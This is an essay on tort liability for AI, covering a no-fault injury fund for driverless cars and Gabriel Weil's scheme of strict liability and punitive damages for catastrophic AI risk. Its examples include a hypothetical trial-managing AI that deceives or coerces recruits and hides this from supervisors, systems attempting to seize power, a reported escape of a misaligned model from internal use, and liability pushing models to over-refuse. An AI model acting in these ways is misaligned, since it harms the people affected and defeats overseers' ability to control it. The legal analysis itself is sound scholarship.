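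Manufacturers would at first pay into the fund according to their share of the market, and later according to how often and how severely their cars injured people. Suppose the fund pays out $1 billion in a year. A company with 30 percent of the market would initially owe $300 million, even if its cars had caused only $100 million of the claims. Once the fund had enough data, that company would owe about $100 million, and every injury it prevented would lower its bill.

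The victim would file a claim with the car owner's insurer, which would earn a commission for passing it to the fund, much as private insurers handle federal flood insurance. An administrative judge in each state would settle disputes, mostly by reviewing documents, and federal courts would have only limited power to overturn the decisions.

### What a victim would receive

MER would pay medical costs without a cap, minus small copayments. Abraham and Rabin suggest copayments of $25 for an office visit and up to 10 percent of a hospital bill, with a ceiling of perhaps $1,000. MER would also pay up to $1 million for lost wages, indexed to inflation, and up to $500,000 for permanent or long-term injuries, according to a schedule. The heirs of someone killed would receive up to $1 million, depending on their age and relationship to the victim.

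Suppose a driverless car hits a 35-year-old engineer, who can never return to her job. She has $400,000 in medical bills, $1.3 million in lost wages and an injury worth $300,000 on the schedule. MER would pay about $1.7 million, leaving $300,000 of her wages uncovered. She would recover that $300,000 only if she or the car's owner had bought extra cover, which Abraham and Rabin would allow up to perhaps $10 million. In a lawsuit she might win the full $2 million or more, but she could also lose, and a lawyer charging a third would leave her about $1.33 million of a $2 million award.

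The wage limit is partly meant to be fair to low earners. Every buyer would pay for the coverage through the price of the car, so a higher limit would make low earners subsidize high earners' larger wage claims. But the limits also weaken the claim that manufacturers would bear the full cost of accidents. The U.S. Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. A manufacturer that expected to pay $1 million per death would have too little financial reason to adopt a safeguard costing $5 million per life saved, unless it feared punitive damages or lost sales.

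### Collisions with conventional cars

When MER began, three-quarters of vehicles would still be conventional. If vehicles collided at random and all crashed equally often, about 38 percent of two-car collisions would involve one driverless and one conventional car, and only 6 percent would involve two driverless cars. Abraham and Rabin are least certain about how MER should treat the mixed collisions.

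If a driver of a conventional car were hurt in a collision with a driverless car and kept her ordinary right to sue, she would usually have to prove a defect in the driverless car, which is the dispute MER is supposed to avoid. Congress could instead let her claim from MER, or require owners of conventional cars to insure themselves against such injuries. Abraham and Rabin prefer either option to a lawsuit but do not choose between them in *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Bloomberg Law, 2018), a shorter version of their article.

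Letting the driver of a conventional car claim from Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER) after a collision with a driverless car would give manufacturers a reason to build cars that avoid careless human drivers. It would also make buyers of driverless cars pay for injuries to drunk drivers who ran into those cars. Abraham and Rabin suggest excluding drivers whose negligence was egregious if the driverless car played only a minimal part, but that would bring arguments about fault back into a no-fault system. They also suggest a temporary tax credit for buyers of driverless cars. Compulsory insurance would make owners of conventional cars pay for their own risk, but it would weaken manufacturers' incentive. Many owners would also go without it. Abraham and Rabin cite figures showing that 12.6 percent of drivers lacked the liability insurance their states required.

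Abraham and Rabin would prefer to abolish an injured driverless-car passenger's claims against the other driver. A passenger hit by a drunk driver would then collect from MER, and the drunk driver would owe her no ordinary tort damages. Abraham and Rabin think little deterrence would be lost, because liability insurance already shields drivers from most of the cost. If Congress rejected this, they would let her sue the other driver for losses above the MER limits.

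Some disputes about what caused a crash would remain even without human drivers. Ellen Bublick, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2018, points out that weather, road design and signals from other vehicles will still contribute to crashes. If a car skids on an icy, badly banked curve, someone has to decide whether the injury arose from the car's operation. She also considers MER less novel than Abraham and Rabin do, since scholars had long proposed enterprise liability, in which a business pays for the injuries its activity causes, without proof of fault or defect.

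### Logue's wider scheme and Geistfeld's objection

Kyle Logue would avoid the problem of mixed collisions by covering human-driven cars too. In a 2019 essay for the Cato Institute, he proposed making carmakers pay for injuries and property damage from every new car, whether a person or a computer was driving. He would probably limit payment to economic losses, leaving out pain and suffering.

Logue's scheme would also correct an imbalance in prices. Suppose a driverless car causes $200 of injuries a year on average and a conventional car causes $1,000. MER would build the $200 into the price of the driverless car, while victims and their health insurers would continue to pay much of the $1,000. Logue's scheme would make each car's price reflect the injuries it causes, which would favor the driverless car. Abraham and Rabin doubt that MER would slow the spread of driverless cars, because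 they expect manufacturers to earn large profits and face more predictable costs than under products liability.

Under Logue's rule, new cars would cost more than older ones exempt from the scheme, and he does not know how poorer families would afford them or how long a carmaker should stay responsible for a car. Carmakers would also need insurers to monitor bad drivers and charge them more. His 2026 plan for AI injuries, also modeled on workers' compensation, requires that the remaining risk be insurable, with accidents happening independently of one another. Driverless cars mostly meet this requirement, but a single bad software update could cause crashes across a whole fleet at once.

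Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues against strict enterprise liability mainly because of its cost. Many victims already have health insurance, and a company's liability insurance covers the same injuries again. Consumers pay for the first policy through premiums and for the second through higher prices. If the extra insurance costs more than the losses the liability rule prevents, the people the rule is supposed to protect end up worse off.

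MER partly addresses this by specifying which insurer ultimately pays. The engineer's health insurer might pay the hospital within weeks, and MER would later reimburse it. The insurer's loss would fall to almost nothing, which should eventually lower premiums, and the engineer could not collect twice for the same bill. But two organizations would still have to process the $400,000. Abraham and Rabin acknowledge that making health insurance pay first would be simpler, but they reject it because manufacturers would then escape much of the cost of the injuries. Logue also concedes that medical cover bought through car insurers is almost certainly much more expensive than ordinary health insurance.

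Geistfeld's objection is weaker for lost wages, since few people have private long-term disability insurance and MER would mostly fill a gap. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that insurers will offer policies, but the objection would remain because consumers could be paying twice for the same protection.

### Robotaxis and the Tesla verdict

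The 25 percent threshold is still far off. The United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, so MER would begin only when more than 70 million were highly automated. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had about 2,500 cars in service in late 2025. Even 100,000 robotaxis would be less than 0.05 percent of registered vehicles.

Abraham and Rabin also assumed that families would own many of these cars and that most other passengers would be relatives. Waymo instead runs a fleet for paying customers, using its own driving system in cars that other companies build. MER would charge the vehicle's manufacturer, which would have to recover the money from Waymo by contract, even though Waymo controls the software. Fleet ownership makes the exclusion for owners' negligence more important. If a taxi crashed because the operator had not cleaned a sensor, an injured passenger would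 have to sue the operator for negligence.

Some familiar disputes would also continue under MER. Axios' *Assigning blame when robots drive* (2025) reports that a cyclist sued Avride after colliding with one of its delivery robots in Austin. He says the robot failed to yield, while Avride blames his negligence. If MER covered such robots, the two sides could have much the same argument over whether the injury arose from the robot's operation.

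The best-known recent verdict on automated driving, *Benavides v. Tesla*, involved a system MER would not have covered. In 2019 a Tesla owner in Florida was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent at fault and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which cites Electrek.

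The case would have stayed in the courts under MER because a human was supposed to be supervising the car. But more than four-fifths of the award was punitive, and Abraham and Rabin would leave punitive damages to state law, so manufacturers could still owe large sums under MER even for fully driverless cars. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, or about $129 million.

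A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026. Abraham and Rabin hoped a single federal system would prevent separate state laws of this kind, but Congress has shown little sign of wanting to replace lawsuits. The SELF DRIVE Act, which passed the House in 2017 but not the Senate, would have preserved common-law liability, and the AI LEAD Act would create new rights to sue.

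## Strict liability and punitive damages for catastrophic AI risk: Weil

A fund like MER can pay for car crashes because they happen often and no single one would ruin a manufacturer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro Law, is concerned with disasters so large that the company responsible could not pay for them, or that would leave nobody alive to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. He proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller harms with the same causes.

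### Where negligence falls short

Nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe. Weil thinks many negligence suits would fail for this reason, because the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Courts also seldom ask whether an activity was worth its risk, which is the gap in negligence that Shavell identified. Weil told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that courts are unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built a different kind of AI.

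With AI, that gap could be enormous. Suppose releasing a model gives a company a 50 percent chance of earning $100 billion and carries a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a round figure near those that federal agencies use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. The release therefore has an expected cost of $80 billion and an expected profit of $50 billion. Unless other people gain at least $30 billion from the model, its release would be expected to do the world more harm than good, but the company would still expect to come out ahead because it can lose no more than everything it has.

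In a later manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (July 2026), Weil wrote that negligence "has no purchase" on failures that current science cannot predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for instance, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behavior unpredictable.

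Ramakrishnan is probably right about a model that encourages a child's suicide. But jurors may not think a one-in-a-million risk is enough to make a release careless, and Weil is very concerned about risks of that size.

The two also disagree about causation. A victim who shows that a developer tested too little must still show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this will be difficult because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

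### Three changes to the law

Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals as an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Judges could do this without altering the doctrine, though he doesn't expect them to unless they are convinced of the danger. Renee Henson also favors this approach in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, pointing out that the creators of AI admit they do not know what it can do.

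Existing case law gives them less support than the comparison with dynamite suggests. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. The doctrine also covers only uncommon activities, and building models with dangerous capabilities will become more common as more companies learn how. He also doubts that courts could draw a clear line. If a model that can attack a power grid on its own is abnormally dangerous, courts would still have to decide whether one that only finds flaws in sophisticated code is too.

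Strict liability alone would cover only harm that a company can pay for. To cover larger harms, Weil would expand punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter. Victims must usually prove malice or recklessness to get them, a requirement Weil would drop. He draws on work by Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky, who argued that damages should rise as the chance of a successful suit falls. If only one victim in ten sues, that victim must collect ten times her loss for the company to pay for all the harm. Weil extends the idea to catastrophes whose victims could not collect at all. Courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's approach, and Weil told Filan that he expects legislation to be necessary.

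Legislators would also have to change how tort law values death. In almost every state, survivors can sue for what they lost, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because no survivors would be left to sue.

Weil also proposes compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the amount of cover accordingly, so a more capable model would need a larger policy. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not release the model. Weil wants insurers involved because some developers dismiss catastrophic risk, and the threat of damages will not deter a company that never expects to pay them. Geistfeld's objection that liability insurance duplicates victims' own cover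 matters less here, since the purpose is to price the risk. However, California and some other states forbid insurance against punitive damages. Unless legislators lifted those bans, insurers there would have little reason to price catastrophic risk.

### The formula

Weil illustrates his scheme with an AI system that manages a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes them ill, and they sue. The harm is limited, but the developer could not have been confident that such a system would do no greater harm.

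In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives this formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the plaintiff's share of the punitive damages.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, meaning harm too large for anyone to collect damages for it.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
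- CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for.
- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, EP is 1. If they cut it by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the harms in CT.

With a one-in-a-million risk of an $80 quadrillion loss, N is $80 billion. Suppose the trial causes $40 million of harm, $2 million of it to one plaintiff. If her injury has average elasticity, so that EP/EA is 1, she receives one-twentieth of N, or $4 billion.

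The last ratio gives larger awards for harms with a higher elasticity. If half of the $40 million came from deception, with an elasticity of 0.9, and half from ordinary dosing errors, with an elasticity of 0.1, the average would be 0.5. A deceived patient with $2 million in harm would then receive $7.2 billion, while a patient with the same harm from a dosing error would receive $800 million. The total would still be $80 billion. Because these sums are meant to deter and not to compensate, Weil suggests diverting part of them to an AI safety fund.

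### Expected harm or actual harm

The formula works as intended only if CT is the harm that the developer could have expected at the time of release. Suppose a system like the one in the trial has a one-in-ten chance of causing $40 million of harm and otherwise causes none, so the expected harm is $4 million. If CT is $4 million, the plaintiff with a $2 million loss receives half of N, or $40 billion, and all the plaintiffs together receive $800 billion. The developer has a one-in-ten chance of owing that amount, so its expected bill is $80 billion, which equals N.

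If CT is instead the $40 million of harm that actually happened, the plaintiffs share $80 billion. The developer still has only a one-in-ten chance of owing that amount, so its expected liability is $8 billion, a tenth of the risk it created.

Weil defines CT as expected harm, but when he explains how to estimate it, he refers to the harm that the system has "actually done". His worked example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) uses actual harm. A hundred trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm from a system that carried a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. N is therefore $2 billion, and each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would expect in advance to pay the full $2 billion only if such a case were certain to arise.

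Basing awards on expected harm corrects the incentive but makes them too large to collect. The $800 billion award would bankrupt almost any company, and if the chance of a smaller case were one in a hundred, the award would have to be $8 trillion. Weil told Filan that liability policies currently cover at most about $10 billion. His paper assumed that companies could insure harms of up to $1 trillion, but he would start with a lower threshold and let developers show that they could buy more cover.

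### What a jury would have to estimate

Most of the uncertainty in the formula comes from N. Weil suggests that specialists estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the system could follow it and the chance that it would if it could. If both are 1 in 1,000, the combined risk is 1 in 1 million. An equally qualified expert might put both at 1 in 10,000, which would cut N from $80 billion to $800 million. The sum across known routes would be a minimum, since testers may have missed some.

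The economist Robin Hanson had proposed limiting jurors' discretion by tying punitive damages to a fixed checklist of danger signs. Weil considers that formula arbitrary because it gives every sign equal weight and many of the signs are matters of degree. He accepts that juries will make mistakes but thinks developers will still have the right incentive if those mistakes are not biased in either direction.

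That reply doesn't account for bankruptcy. Suppose N is really $80 billion, a company is worth $100 billion, and half of all juries would set the punitive damages at $20 billion and half at $140 billion. The awards average $80 billion, but the company can pay at most $100 billion, so it would pay only $60 billion on average.

Weil also argues that any policy on AI risk requires estimating that risk, and that a jury is better placed to do so than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. But N is supposed to reflect what the developer knew or should have known at the time of release. Weil would let evaluators use the failure to decide which routes to examine, but not to raise their estimates of how likely those routes were. Jurors may struggle to observe that limit after hearing how an AI system deceived sick people.

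### The constitutional limit

Even if the estimate were perfect, a court might reject the award on appeal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards with a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages above single digits would satisfy constitutional due process. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1, and for the plaintiff who receives $4 billion it is 2,000 to 1. If judges limited her punitive damages to nine times her loss, she would get $18 million. All the plaintiffs together would get $360 million, less than half a percent of N.

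*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) creates another difficulty, because the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of N consists of possible harm to such people. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is more helpful to Weil. In that case, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

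Weil hopes that a statute would satisfy the Court by giving companies fair notice. A statute would give that notice, but it's far from clear that it would justify a ratio in the thousands. This seems to be the most serious legal obstacle to his plan, since neither a state legislature nor Congress can override the Constitution.

### Insolvency and catastrophes without warning

Ramakrishnan raises a different problem with strict liability for harms that exceed a company's means. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the company took reasonable care by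 choosing the safer release, and it would then owe nothing.

This is a good argument against adopting strict liability by itself. Weil's punitive damages would restore the difference between the two releases, because N would be $10 billion for one and $50 billion for the other. But the company would pay them only if a smaller case arose first.

Weil calls such cases warning shots, and he concedes that his scheme works poorly if developers do not expect any. Filan suggested that a very capable system might behave well or do something terrible without being caught. Weil replied that some systems would pursue narrow goals without caring whether they were caught, as in the clinical trial, and that others would try to seize power and fail. Ramakrishnan reports that a misaligned model in internal use at a frontier company has already escaped and caused mischief outside. Such an incident can lead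 to punitive damages only if someone suffers a loss that tort law compensates.

The scheme can work even if warning shots are rare or never happen, because a developer that expects to pay for them will try to prevent them. But the developer may remove the small failures without reducing the large risk, for example by keeping its model out of clinical trials while giving it wide access to computer systems. Weil's formula is meant to discourage this. If CT is expected harm, making warning shots rarer raises the punitive damages in each remaining case, so the developer's expected liability stays the same until no such cases remain. Expected liability would instead fall by half when the chance of a warning shot is halved if CT is actual harm.

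### Whether tort law should lead or fill gaps

The 2024 exchange in the online publication *Lawfare* was about how large a role tort law should play. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that its role should be important but secondary, filling gaps until the government introduced meaningful regulation. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms, worried that strict liability would hold back innovation, and feared that courts would move too slowly.

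Weil replied that regulators would need to know how large the risks are and what to do about them, but developers have most of the expertise. Rules and negligence law can make companies adopt established safety practices. Strict liability also rewards companies for discovering better ones, which matters more when established practices are inadequate. He answered the concern about speed by asking legislators to set the liability rules in advance.

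Van der Merwe and his coauthors suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model for AI. The act requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance but limits their liability, leaving the public to bear the cost of the worst accidents. Weil objected that it relieves companies of the risks he most wants them to consider. He thinks this may be tolerable for reactors, because regulators know how to make them safe, but not for AI.

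Weil wants some regulation too. Tort law cannot easily address election disinformation, theft of models by foreign governments, or the pressure that one company's release puts on its rivals to hurry. His insurance requirement, which he admits is "a bit of a hybrid", also depends on a regulator that can judge how dangerous a model is, and he doubts governments have that kind of expertise.

### Benefits to others and reasons not to look

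In a 2026 article, Ramakrishnan also argues that developers earn only part of the value their models create, so making them pay for all the harm could lead them to withhold useful abilities. If a user asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, the answer usually helps, but a few people may use it to hurt themselves. A developer that must pay for every such injury has a reason to make its model refuse too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if providing the answer was unjustified.

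Weil would reward public benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block the medical answer. Only a subsidy for the ability to give that answer would help, he argues, and he doubts that any legislature could run such a scheme. His argument is strong against strict liability for everyday chatbot injuries but weaker against a rule limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities. He notes, however, that even a model with advanced hacking skills could help defenders more than attackers.

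He is more worried that liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating and disclosing danger. An internal test showing that a model can help build a biological weapon may later be used as evidence against the company, and outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover such risks. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make some of these incentives worse. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attackers used. Access through the company's own servers leaves records, so a strictly liable company has a reason to prefer publishing the weights. A company has the same reason under negligence law, but there a jury might also find the release careless.

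Under Weil's formula, a single alarming test could add billions of dollars to N. Weil would count what the developer should have known as well as what it knew, so the developer would not always benefit from ignorance. But a court would have to work out what the tests it did not run would have shown.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms or to hire independent evaluators. He doubts this would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision before anyone is hurt.

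### The model bill and the states

The closest legislative text to Weil's strict liability proposal is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), released in July, treats frontier AI development as an ultrahazardous activity, but only when a model causes catastrophic harm. Such harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, whether from one event or built up over 12 months.

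The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Developers would be strictly liable, but companies that only deploy the models would be exempt. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. Victims could bring class actions, and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties.

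The institute's summary mentions neither punitive damages for unrealized risk nor compulsory insurance. The deceived patients in Weil's trial, whose losses total $10 million, could not use the bill's strict liability rule. The rule would work for disasters costing a few billion dollars, which a large developer could pay for, but it would not give companies a reason to treat a $5 trillion disaster as worse than a $1 trillion one.

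Weil still presents his three tools as a package, for example in a Harvard talk described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. In 2024 he told Filan that he was discussing parts of the package with state legislators, and that many of them were afraid to oppose the technology industry. He also acknowledged that statutes changing tort law almost always make it harder to sue.

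The state laws that Ramakrishnan discusses, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, instead require frontier developers to disclose their safety protocols. A federal ban on state AI regulation could block such laws. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium, arguing that it would leave a regulatory vacuum.
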